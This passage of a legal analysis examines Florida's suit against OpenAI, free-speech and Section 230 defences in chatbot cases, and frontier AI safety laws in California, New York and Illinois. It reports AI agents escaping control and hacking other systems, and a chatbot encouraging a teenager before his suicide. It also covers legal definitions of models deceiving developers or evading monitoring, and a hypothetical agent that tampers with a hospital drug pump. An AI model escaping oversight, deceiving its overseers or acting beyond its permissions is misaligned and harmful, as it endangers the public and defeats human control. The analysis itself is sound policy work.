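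The statute's definition of trade or commerce covers advertising, offering, providing and distributing goods or services. OpenAI does all of these with ChatGPT. But when its engineers train a model that nobody outside the company can use, they aren't yet offering it to anyone.

Florida's best answer is that FDUTPA lets the attorney general sue to stop someone who is likely to violate the act. A court can also place reasonable restrictions on a defendant's future activities to keep it out of the same type of business. That power is useful against, for example, a telemarketer who closes one fraudulent company and opens another under a new name. Florida can argue that OpenAI has repeatedly released unsafe products while calling them safe, and is likely to do so again with each new model. But the telemarketer's new company would cheat people in the same way as the old one, while a new model may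 differ from earlier ones, so the state would need evidence about what OpenAI's next model will do and how the company will describe it.

Federal consumer law gives Florida some support, and FDUTPA tells Florida courts to give it great weight. In 1965 the US Supreme Court considered a television commercial in which shaving cream appeared to soften sandpaper enough to shave it. The "sandpaper" was loose sand on plexiglass. The Court upheld an order that barred similar tricks in advertisements for the company's other products. By the same reasoning, a judge could forbid OpenAI from making unsupported safety claims about any future model. But the order did not stop the company from making shaving cream or require outsiders to approve new formulas.

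Public nuisance is a more natural basis for the development order, because it doesn't require a sale or a deceived customer. If OpenAI's agents keep breaking into other people's computers, the state could plausibly call that a danger to the public, whether or not the company has released the model behind them. Courts can stop a nuisance before it starts, though they usually require the harm to be nearly certain. The state would also have to show a danger to the public in Florida and overcome the doubts about whether nuisance law applies to products at all.

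A simpler problem is that the June complaint asks for nothing about new models. A temporary injunction is supposed to protect the relief that a plaintiff may win at trial, so a judge could refuse the development order for this reason alone. Uthmeier could fix this by adding the request to the complaint, since Florida courts allow amendments fairly freely.

Even if Florida overcomes these obstacles, OpenAI will object that the state is trying to govern work done in California. An order halting only the release of new models in Florida would be easier to defend against that objection, and it would fit FDUTPA because releasing a model is trade or commerce. But it would do nothing about agents that escape during testing, the danger Florida added in its motion.

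Florida has a reasonable chance of winning orders about advertising and some protections for children, but a poor chance of winning the order about development. Asking for that order could still help the state, because a hearing on the agent incidents might require OpenAI to explain under oath what happened, and companies sometimes offer concessions to avoid that.

### OpenAI's response and the state of the case

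OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Axios that the public wants assurance about AI safety and that this starts with how developers themselves act. He added that the company wanted to work with Florida and other states on industry-wide policies. The statement Walker and Lotz quote does not address the individual orders or Uthmeier's invitation to join the motion. In November, OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its stricter safety requirements were slowing its releases.

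Florida's case for halting development is based on a danger that several companies are creating, so the call for industry-wide rules is a better objection to the development order than to the orders about ChatGPT.

Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* (2026), an entry in a database of technology policy, lists the motion as under deliberation and shows no later event. No hearing or ruling on it had been reported by early December 2026, more than two months after the filing. The motion therefore does not yet prevent OpenAI from developing models or offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida. If the judge grants any of the requested orders, OpenAI can appeal without waiting for a trial, but it would have to obey them during the appeal unless a court suspended them.

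### The San Francisco suit

On November 12, Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy organization, and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). They want to block further development of the most advanced models, a broader request than Florida's. CBS News' *OpenAI countersues Apple over allegations of stealing trade secrets* summarizes their claim that the companies are knowingly building technology that poses catastrophic risks to humanity. Like Florida, they cite warnings from the companies' own leaders.

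The plaintiffs avoid two of Florida's problems. They have sued five developers, so no defendant can complain that it alone would have to stop, although developers abroad and smaller American ones could continue. They also rely on California's laws against unfair business practices, and because most of the defendants are based in California, it is harder to object that an outsider is regulating their work.

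The nonprofits are worse off than Florida in other respects. Since 2004, private plaintiffs have been able to sue under California's unfair competition law only if they lost money or property because of the practice they challenge. In 2023 the state's supreme court allowed a doctors' association to meet this requirement by showing that it had diverted staff time to deal with an insurer's policy. The nonprofits may be able to show that they spent money responding to AI risks, but the companies will dispute whether that spending was a loss or just ordinary advocacy work. Private groups also lack a presumption that helps governments. When a California government sues to enforce a law that provides for injunctions, and shows that it will probably win, courts presume that denying an injunction would harm the public more than granting it would harm the defendant.

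The plaintiffs also have to persuade a judge to decide the question at all. California courts sometimes decline unfair competition cases that would require them to set economic policy, because they consider legislators and regulators better placed to do it. Halting frontier AI development at five of the largest American companies would be an unusually clear example of setting such policy. The companies can also argue that California's legislature considered frontier AI and chose in SB 53 to require disclosure instead of a halt.

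## Free speech and platform immunity as defences for chatbot makers

Florida's claims rest on state law, but OpenAI has two federal defenses that could defeat some of them even if the state proves the facts it alleges. The First Amendment limits court judgments as well as statutes, so a company can raise it against a claim for damages or an injunction. Section 230 blocks many claims over what other people post online. The most closely watched Florida ruling on chatbots and free speech came in a mother's suit against a different company.

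### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III was a 14-year-old from Orlando who used Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, says he fell in love with one based on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. Rinkerman quotes parts of their conversations from the court's opinion. The character asked the boy to stay faithful to it and, in their last exchange, urged him to come home to it. He killed himself moments later, in February 2024. Garcia sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, its two founders, and Google, where she says the underlying model was first built.

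Character Technologies filed the first motion to dismiss in any of the chatbot suits, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*. It argued that the First Amendment bars tort suits over harmful speech, including speech that allegedly led to a suicide, and cited earlier suits over music, films and video games that courts had dismissed. According to Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends* (2025), Garcia replied that a program's text predictions are not speech, and that the amendment would not protect output this harmful even if they were.

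Judge Anne Conway let most of the suit go ahead on May 21, 2025. She agreed that the company could assert its users' right to receive speech, but said she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" because the company had listed other protected media without explaining how a language model resembles them. She left the question open. The Associated Press (2025) reported that she had rejected the defense "at least for now", which is more accurate than Courthouse News's report that she had ruled that the models are not speech.

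The law professor Eric Goldman attacked the ruling in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, writing that words strung together are speech by definition and that the real question is whose speech they are. He suspected that the company relied on its users' rights because calling itself the publisher would have made it easier to sue for defamation. That left the company defending a listener's right to hear something that had allegedly addicted him and contributed to his death.

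Goldman is probably right that chatbot output is speech. If it were not, the First Amendment would not stop Florida from making it illegal for chatbots to criticize the governor, and few judges would accept that. But treating the output as speech protects developers less than the industry hopes, because states can punish some speech, including fraud and incitement to immediate violence.

Conway also had to decide whether the app was a product. Courts generally don't treat ideas as products. She compared two earlier cases, which *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers* (Rinkerman, 2026) summarizes. In 2002, after a mother blamed the video game *Mortal Kombat* for her son's stabbing, a Connecticut court held that the game was not a product because the harm came from its ideas. In 2022, after a Lyft driver hit someone, a Florida judge held that the Lyft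 app was a product because the alleged defect had nothing to do with what the app expressed. Conway put Character.AI's lack of age checks and reporting tools in the same category as the Lyft defect.

Goldman goes too far in calling this distinction nonsensical on the grounds that nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does. A jury can decide whether an app should have checked a child's age without reading any conversations. Conway's distinction helps much less with claims about flattery or emotional manipulation, because a jury can't decide whether a chatbot was too affectionate without reading what it wrote.

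Conway's ruling on the FDUTPA claim bears directly on Florida's suit against OpenAI. She allowed the claim because some characters insisted they were real people and others carried labels such as "Psychologist" and "Therapist". Goldman thought this was closer to gameplay than marketing. Florida's evidence against OpenAI is stronger on this point, because much of it comes from advertisements and public statements rather than chatbot output.

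The speech question never reached an appeals court. FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) argued that the First Amendment protects AI output, and the Center for Democracy & Technology and Electronic Frontier Foundation's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025) also supported an immediate appeal. Conway refused to allow one in July 2025, and the parties announced a settlement in January 2026. They kept most of the terms private, though the companies agreed to add safety features for users under 18. AEI, a free-market think tank, had warned that Conway's approach would deter the development of AI tools if other courts followed it. A trial judge's ruling doesn't bind other judges, so the state judge in Highlands County can decide how much weight to give it.

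### The Florida State University suits

The speech question has since come up again in federal court in Tallahassee. Vandana Joshi, whose husband Tiru Chabba died in the shooting, sued OpenAI in May 2026. Elizabeth Mall, a wounded bystander, sued in July. Another survivor, Reese Gourley, sued OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies in August (Sutton, 2026, *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*).

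Their lawyers have good reason to focus on a chatbot's design rather than its words. Mall's *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026) describes ChatGPT's flattery, personality, memory and system for flagging dangerous users as features that OpenAI's engineers can adjust. That is plausible, but the design argument fits the shooting less well than it fitted Garcia's case, because a curt chatbot with no memory could also have told the gunman when the student union was busy. In Garcia's case, the chatbot's affection was part of the alleged harm.

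Reason's *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting* (2026) defends OpenAI on the grounds that ChatGPT seems to have given neutral information in response to questions that did not obviously come from a would-be murderer. Joshi makes the more serious allegation that ChatGPT fed the gunman's delusions and endorsed his view of himself as rational. If the full logs support her allegation, the design claims become much stronger.

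In its October motion to dismiss, OpenAI argues, among other things, that a chatbot's maker is not liable when a criminal uses factual information from the chatbot. Courts have long protected publishers in similar situations. In 1991 a federal appeals court in California rejected a suit by two people who needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms and eating poisonous ones. The court held that the publisher had no duty to check the book's accuracy and that the ideas in a book are not a product.

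Joshi replies that OpenAI cannot use the First Amendment to shield its *conduct*, according to Law360. Her claim that OpenAI should have alerted a human fits this argument best. Mall's complaint quotes OpenAI's description of a system in which a small team reviews conversations with users who are planning to harm others, can ban those users, and may report an imminent threat to the police. OpenAI also admitted that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. A duty to run that system carefully would not restrict what ChatGPT can say. The plaintiffs would still have to show that OpenAI owed such a duty to strangers, which it denies.

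An older case suggests what might happen if the court treats the chatbot's answers as speech. In 1997 a federal appeals court in Virginia let families sue the publisher of *Hit Man*, a murder manual that a contract killer had followed. But the publisher had conceded, for purposes of the case, that it intended criminals to use the book, and OpenAI has made no such concession.

The other case is more useful to the plaintiffs. In 1992 the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida, upheld damages against *Soldier of Fortune* magazine over a "gun for hire" advertisement that led to a man's murder. It was enough that the advertisement itself made the danger obvious without investigation; the victim's sons did not have to prove that the magazine wanted anyone killed. Joshi's complaint alleges that the gunman's conversations, taken together, would have alerted "any thinking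 human", which seems to meet that standard. OpenAI can answer that advertisements get less protection than other speech, and that the danger here was visible only to someone who read the whole sequence. The second answer is weaker than it sounds, because OpenAI's software had the whole sequence.

News coverage through early December 2026 shows no ruling on OpenAI's October request.

### Section 230

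Under the key sentence of Section 230, an online service shall not "be treated as the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. To use this defence, a company must show that it runs an online service, that the claim treats it as a publisher or speaker, and that the information came from another "information content provider". The statute defines that term as anyone responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the information.

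OpenAI can easily meet the first requirement, but the third is a problem because its own model writes ChatGPT's answers. Joshi anticipates the defense in the complaint, arguing that OpenAI itself creates and develops those answers.

The best argument for immunity is that a chatbot rearranges other people's material in response to a user's request, much as a search engine does. Courts have protected search engines even when the rearrangement caused the harm. In 2016 a federal appeals court in Ohio rejected a suit by a man whose name appeared in a Google result next to the words "indecency with a child". The words came from a different case listed on the same page, and Google's software had shortened the text so that his name and the phrase ran together. The court held that this automated editing did not make Google the author. If ChatGPT searches the web and quotes a hunting site on how a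 safety catch works, it is hard to see why OpenAI should have less protection than Google.

This argument gets weaker as the model writes more. Google's software only cut words, whereas a chatbot composes new sentences, sets their tone and can invent facts that appear in none of its sources. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested during a 2023 Supreme Court oral argument that AI that generates poetry or polemics goes beyond selecting and digesting content, and so falls outside the immunity. His remark has no legal force, but it follows the wording of the statute. Altman told a Senate hearing that year that he did not think Section 230 was the right framework for AI.

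Section 230 immunity would be very valuable to OpenAI if it applied. In 2001 the Florida Supreme Court held that the statute barred a mother's negligence suit against America Online, even though she alleged that the company had received complaints about a user selling child sexual abuse material through its chat rooms. That precedent binds the judge in Highlands County. The immunity would not cover OpenAI's own advertisements, because nobody else provided them.

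OpenAI would also have trouble combining the two defenses, because it would have to argue that ChatGPT's words came from other people to use Section 230, and that they are its own to claim a speaker's rights under the First Amendment. In 2024 a federal appeals court in Philadelphia used this logic against TikTok, ruling that the company's video recommendations were its own speech and that Section 230 therefore did not protect them. A company can avoid the contradiction by relying on its users' right to receive information, as Character Technologies did.

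### Florida's social media law and minors

The litigation over HB 3, Florida's 2024 social media law, is the best available guide to how federal courts might view a ban on minors using ChatGPT. Judge Mark Walker, who blocked the law in June 2025, was also assigned Joshi's suit. Florida had meanwhile sued Snap, the owner of Snapchat, under HB 3. That September, Minsky (2025) reported in *Fla. Urges 11th Circ. To Remand Snap Inc. Suit To State Court* that the state was arguing on appeal that the Snap case belonged in state court. Florida later argued the same about its case against OpenAI.

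The Eleventh Circuit voted two to one to let Florida enforce HB 3 during the appeal. The majority thought the law probably regulated platforms according to their features rather than what people say on them. Courts apply a more lenient test to such laws, called intermediate scrutiny, under which a law must serve an important public interest without restricting much more speech than it needs to. The majority thought HB 3 would probably pass this test as a way to protect children from addictive platforms. It was predicting the outcome of the appeal, which the court had not yet decided.

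The order helps Florida, because the state can also describe ChatGPT's flattery and its efforts to prolong conversations as addictive features. But HB 3 is much narrower than the ban Florida wants against OpenAI. The law covers a platform only if it has features such as endless scrolling or autoplaying video and at least a tenth of its daily users under 16 average two hours or more a day on it. It also doesn't apply to 16- and 17-year-olds, whereas the ban would cover every minor, however little they used ChatGPT.

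Florida is also seeking this ban through a court order rather than a statute. In *Madsen v. Women's Health Center* (1994), a case about protests at a Florida abortion clinic, the US Supreme Court held that even a content-neutral injunction must burden no more speech than necessary, a stricter test than a similar statute would face. The Court reasoned that injunctions carry a greater risk of censorship and selective treatment than general laws do. Florida would struggle to explain why a flat ban is necessary when parental consent, time limits or a restricted version for teenagers might be enough.

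The First Amendment is less of an obstacle to mandatory age checks than it used to be. Goldman wrote in his criticism of Conway's ruling that "until we hear otherwise" it forbids governments to require them online. A month after the ruling, the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that makes pornographic websites verify their visitors' ages. But minors have no right to see that material, whereas most of what they read on ChatGPT is lawful for them. A court could therefore approve age checks that lead to a safer version of ChatGPT and still reject a complete ban.

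### Warnings, outputs and development

The speech defense is weakest against orders about warnings and advertising. A court can forbid OpenAI to make specific claims that the state has proved misleading. But Uthmeier's broadest version of the advertising order would also ban true claims, which a court can't do as easily.

States can also require factual warnings. In 1985 the Supreme Court upheld a rule that lawyers who advertise "no recovery, no legal fees" must mention that clients who lose may still owe court costs. Courts are this lenient only when the warning is factual and uncontroversial. In 2023 a federal appeals court stopped California from requiring a cancer warning for the weedkiller glyphosate, because most regulators had not found that it causes cancer. Courts would almost certainly uphold a required notice that ChatGPT makes mistakes, but a warning that it causes addiction or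 cognitive decline would need much better evidence.

OpenAI's defense is much stronger when the state tries to control what ChatGPT says. The order against human attributes would forbid a chatbot to use the word "I", which is hard to describe as anything but a rule about words. The order against prolonging conversations is closer to a rule about design, but OpenAI could cite an Illinois case in which a court rejected claims that the game platform Roblox was addictive. In a passage Goldman quotes, the court said that "addictive" seemed to be "another way of saying" that the game was engaging.

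Minnesota once had a law that treated scandalous newspapers as public nuisances, and it used the law to get a court order shutting one down. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court struck down the law and established that courts should almost never forbid publication in advance. Florida would have a better chance with a narrow order, such as one that stops ChatGPT from giving tactical advice to a user who has just announced a plan to kill someone. Families who sue for damages after a death also avoid the special suspicion courts have of advance bans on speech.

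The order to halt development is harder to classify. It would last until additional safety measures are in place, according to *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development* (Kveglis, 2026). OpenAI can argue that training a model is a step in producing speech, and that states can't avoid the First Amendment by restricting the tools. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used.

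Florida's answer to the First Amendment objection depends on why it wants the halt. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), the Supreme Court let New York close an adult bookstore as a nuisance because customers were having sex and soliciting prostitution there. The closure stopped the store from selling books, but the state was acting against conduct unrelated to the books. Florida could make the same argument about OpenAI's agents, since breaking into someone else's computer is not speech. If it does, the First Amendment is unlikely to stop the order. If the state relies on what future models might say to teenagers, the case looks more like *Near*.

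## The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, two years before Florida asked a judge to restrain OpenAI's new models. The bill, by Senator Scott Wiener, would have made it illegal for large developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. California, New York and Illinois have since enacted much less demanding laws, which require large developers to publish their safety precautions, follow them and report the most serious incidents.

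### SB 1047 and the veto

SB 1047 covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and over $100 million to train. Ten thousand chips that each run 10^15 operations a second would need about 116 days to perform that many operations.

California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) would have imposed duties on developers even before training began. A developer would have had to protect the model from theft, be able to shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol specific enough for an outsider to tell whether the company had followed it. Before using the model, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. If an unreasonable risk of such harm remained, the company could not have released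 the model or used it for much beyond training and testing. An outside auditor would have checked compliance every year, and a senior executive would have had to sign an annual statement to the attorney general.

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly that the bill regulated models by size. He argued that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also criticized the bill for applying strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system, whether or not anyone used it in a high-risk setting. But he wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act.

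Newsom had a point that a small model trained on virology data could be more dangerous than a huge one that writes marketing copy. But that is a reason to cover more models, and SB 53, which he signed exactly a year after vetoing the earlier bill, uses the same computing threshold. The main difference is that SB 53 requires much less of the companies it covers.

### How the bills shrank

After the veto, Newsom convened a working group on frontier models, which reported in June 2025. Wiener wrote SB 53 to carry out its recommendations. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a staff analysis from the last days of the session, calls the bill's approach "very light-touch" and lists legislators' concessions to opponents. Legislators removed independent audits, which would have started in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to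 $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold for the main duties from $100 million to $500 million.

Anthropic supported SB 53. Two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed it, and three others wanted further amendments, though some may not have had time to react to the latest changes. Winshell's *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (2025) attributes the weakening of the bill to lobbying by the tech industry. The Governor of California's announcement, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), presented the law as a way to protect the public while helping the industry grow.

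Much the same happened in New York. In June 2025, the legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act with a ban on deploying models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The act set penalties of up to $10 million for a first offense and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on December 19, 2025, after negotiating a replacement with lawmakers. She signed the replacement on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. The second law replaced the original text with one that closely follows California's, without the ban on deployment and with penalties a tenth as large.

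Illinois based its bill, SB 315, on California's text and added to it. Legislators passed it almost unanimously, and the sponsor, Senator Mary Edly-Allen, dismissed President Trump's threats against state AI laws. "I don't know if you've met Illinois, but we're pretty independent," she said, ABC News reported. Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill on July 6, 2026. He told reporters that Congress and the president should be passing similar legislation but that many of them were "captive to special interests", according to the Daily Herald.

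### What the laws require

The three laws share their thresholds and most of their wording. A *frontier developer* is a company that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. A *large* frontier developer also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, counting its affiliates. *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, an alert from the law firm Crowell & Moring, puts the number of models above the computing threshold at only a handful, but cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. As that number grows, the revenue test will matter more. Under that test, a startup that has raised billions of dollars from investors but sells nothing is not a large developer, however powerful its model.

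The main requirement of *California SB 53* (2025) is that large developers write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". The framework must describe how the company decides that a model is dangerous, reduces the danger, uses outside testers, protects unreleased models from theft and responds to incidents. It must also cover the risks of models that the company uses only internally, including the risk that one evades oversight. A company can change its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

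With each new model, a large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part. It can redact trade secrets and anything whose release would endanger security. It also sends the state confidential summaries of the risks from its internal use of models, normally every three months. Smaller frontier developers have to publish only basic facts about a new model, such as its release date, languages and intended uses. No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, though a statement made reasonably and in good faith is exempt.

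"Catastrophic risk" is a narrow term for a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

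Developers of any size must report a "critical safety incident", which means one of the following:

- someone steals, tampers with or gains unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk comes to pass and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and outside a test meant to provoke such behavior

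The injury requirement excludes some alarming events. If a foreign intelligence service stole the weights of the world's most capable model, the developer would not have to report the theft to any of the three states until someone was injured.

California gives developers 15 days to report an incident. New York and Illinois give them 72 hours from when they have good reason to believe one has occurred. All three states require developers to alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if the incident threatens imminent death or serious injury.

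New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* adds a registration system. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a statement that names its owners, offices and contacts. It must also pay a share of the cost of a new office that will administer the law within the Department of Financial Services. The office can write regulations and consider further reporting requirements, so New York can tighten some of its rules without new legislation.

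Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has a similar registration system and is the only one of the three laws that requires audits. Every year from 2028, a large developer must hire an independent firm with expertise in frontier model safety to check whether the developer has complied with the framework and transparency rules. Neither company may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents, but the developer can require the auditor to read them on the premises and not take copies. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

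California protects employees who warn the authorities about a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law, but only if their job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. If an employee shows that a disclosure contributed to a dismissal, for example, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired the person anyway. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticizes the late amendments that narrowed these rules, and legislators removed contractors from them, according to the Assembly analysis. This part of the law therefore does not protect contractors who test models, even though they may know more about the models than most of the staff.

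The version of SB 315 that the Illinois Senate passed copies much of California's whistleblower section but leaves out the rule on the burden of proof. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, but New York's general labor law already protects workers, including individual contractors, who report a substantial danger to public health or safety.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
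|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audits a year later |
| Incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Reports go to | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Registration | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
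| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Who sues for penalties | Attorney general only | Attorney general only | Attorney general only |

The Illinois penalties also come from the Senate's version. New York and Illinois charge a separate penalty of $1,000 a day for failing to register.

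### An incident at a developer with $600 million in revenue

Suppose a Denver company had revenue of $600 million in 2027 and offers a model above the computing threshold to customers nationwide. At 9 a.m. on Monday, March 6, 2028, its engineers find that an agent they were running internally has escaped their control, entered a hospital's network and changed the settings on a drug pump. One patient is injured, and the agent is still active.

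Loss of control that injures one person is a critical safety incident in all three states. Because other patients are in danger, the company must alert a suitable authority, probably the police or the FBI, by 9 a.m. on Tuesday. It must report to New York and Illinois by 9 a.m. on Thursday. California's deadline is March 21, but the company would probably send all three states much the same report on Thursday, since each requires the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and a short description. None of the laws requires the company to explain in that report what went wrong or what it will change.

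The laws also do not require the company to switch off its other agents, though its own framework might. If the framework promised to suspend all agents after an escape and managers kept them running, each state could seek up to $1 million. If the company also missed every reporting deadline, California could seek another $1 million. New York and Illinois could each seek up to $3 million more if their courts treated the late report as a subsequent violation. The total could reach $10 million, or about 1.7% of the company's annual revenue.

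The states might not tell the public about any of this, because all three exempt incident reports from their public records laws and publish only anonymized totals. The next Illinois audit would check whether the company had followed its framework, and the published summary of that audit might be the first official account the public could read.

If the company's revenue had been $400 million, it would still have had to report the incident, but it could have stayed silent without risking a fine under any of the three laws, because the penalties apply only to large developers. If the engineers had caught the agent inside the hospital's network before it touched the pump, the company would probably have had nothing to report, unless the agent had also deceived them to get out.

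### California's first year

The first public dispute over SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first of its models that it rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the framework required special safeguards at that level against a model that deceives people or hides its abilities, and that the group said OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

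OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only if a model combined high cyber risk with the ability to work independently for long periods, and that it believed this model lacked that ability. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it relied on substitute tests for such autonomy, having no definitive way to measure it. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, wrote that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

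If the case reached court, OpenAI's ambiguity argument might help it less than the company hopes. SB 53's good-faith exception covers misleading statements but not a failure to follow the framework, so a judge would have to decide what the framework meant, much as in a contract dispute. A year earlier, before SB 53, breaking a promise of this kind would have embarrassed OpenAI. Now it could cost the company up to $1 million per violation, although OpenAI can promise less in its next framework.

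A bigger gap appeared after OpenAI's agents broke into other organizations' systems, the incidents that Florida cites in its request to halt development. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover the hack and that Wiener called this a mistake. Nobody is known to have been hurt, and under SB 53, without an injury or a catastrophe, an escaped agent is reportable only if it deceived its developer in a sufficiently dangerous way. SB 1047 used a broader definition that included a model acting on its own, other than at a user's request, if this demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. SB 53 had also been broader until legislators, late in the process, limited some categories to incidents that actually cause harm.

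In September Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules that revive parts of SB 1047, the bill he had vetoed, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). In November his office announced the next steps toward mandatory safety standards and oversight (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Mandatory standards would be a change from SB 53, which leaves each company to set its own.

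There is little official evidence yet on how well SB 53 works. The state's yearly reports on safety incidents and whistleblowers begin in January 2027. By then the Department of Technology must also recommend whether to change the definition of a frontier model, which gives California a chance to address Newsom's earlier complaint about small models.

### What the laws leave out

None of the three laws lets a state order a developer to stop training a model, or to withhold one, because it is dangerous. Developers that break the laws face penalties instead. The closest the laws come to a power to stop development is the registration rule in New York and Illinois, which bars a large developer from developing a frontier model there without a current filing. But the filing only identifies the company and its owners, and neither law requires officials to judge the model's safety before accepting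 it. Under an older law, New York's attorney general can ask a court to stop persistently illegal business conduct, and might use that power against a company that refused to register, though the company could end the case by filing the form.

The laws also set no minimum standard of safety. A framework has to describe how the company deals with each topic, but according to the Assembly analysis of SB 53, the bill prescribes no particular standards for what companies disclose. One developer could promise to shelve any model that can help a novice make a nerve agent, while another could promise only to discuss such a model at a meeting. Both would have addressed the topic, and neither would violate the law if it kept its promise. An Illinois auditor could report that the second company complied fully.

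These laws do not cover most of the harm alleged in Florida's lawsuit. The Florida State University shooting had far fewer victims than the threshold of 50. The definition of catastrophic risk also excludes information that is publicly available in much the same form, which is how OpenAI describes ChatGPT's answers to the gunman. The laws do not address flattery, emotional dependence or children's data. Florida's failed AI bill of rights had the opposite gap, as it left out frontier risk. To cover both children's use of chatbots and frontier risk, a state would need two kinds of statute, as California has with SB 53 and its law on companion chatbots.

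### Paperwork without safety

Critics can fairly call this regulation by paperwork. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan that SB 53's requirements are to "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. He was criticizing OpenAI for allegedly failing to do even that, but he also accurately described the law's weakness. A company that faces penalties for breaking its framework has a reason to write a vague one.

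The American Enterprise Institute, which had urged Florida's governor not to regulate AI, defends this approach in its comparison of the three laws, calling mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The argument is partly persuasive. Detailed testing rules written in 2023 would probably have been designed for chatbots and missed agents that break into other companies' servers. Published frameworks also let outsiders compare developers and notice when one quietly drops a promise.

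A law that makes sense as a starting point may still need to go further. New York requires a little more than California because a company's framework must describe its methods "in detail". Illinois requires considerably more, including an audit, which can establish whether a company ran the tests it described in a way that reading its website can't. Even so, the auditor checks the company against the law and the company's own promises, and Illinois officials may see the report only with redactions. SB 1047 would have given California's attorney general the full version on request.

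Developers may object that even requiring disclosure goes too far. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled hate speech and disinformation, because it forced them to speak on contested subjects. A developer could argue that an assessment of catastrophic risk is also a contested opinion. The states can reasonably answer that most of what they require is factual, such as how a company tests its models and secures its servers.

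### A patchwork of state rules

Lawyers who advise AI companies disagree about whether the laws form a patchwork. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) says that Illinois has added to "an emerging patchwork of state-specific AI laws". Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three laws "substantially harmonized" and says that together they set a national standard in practice, because developers will operate their models in these states as well as elsewhere.

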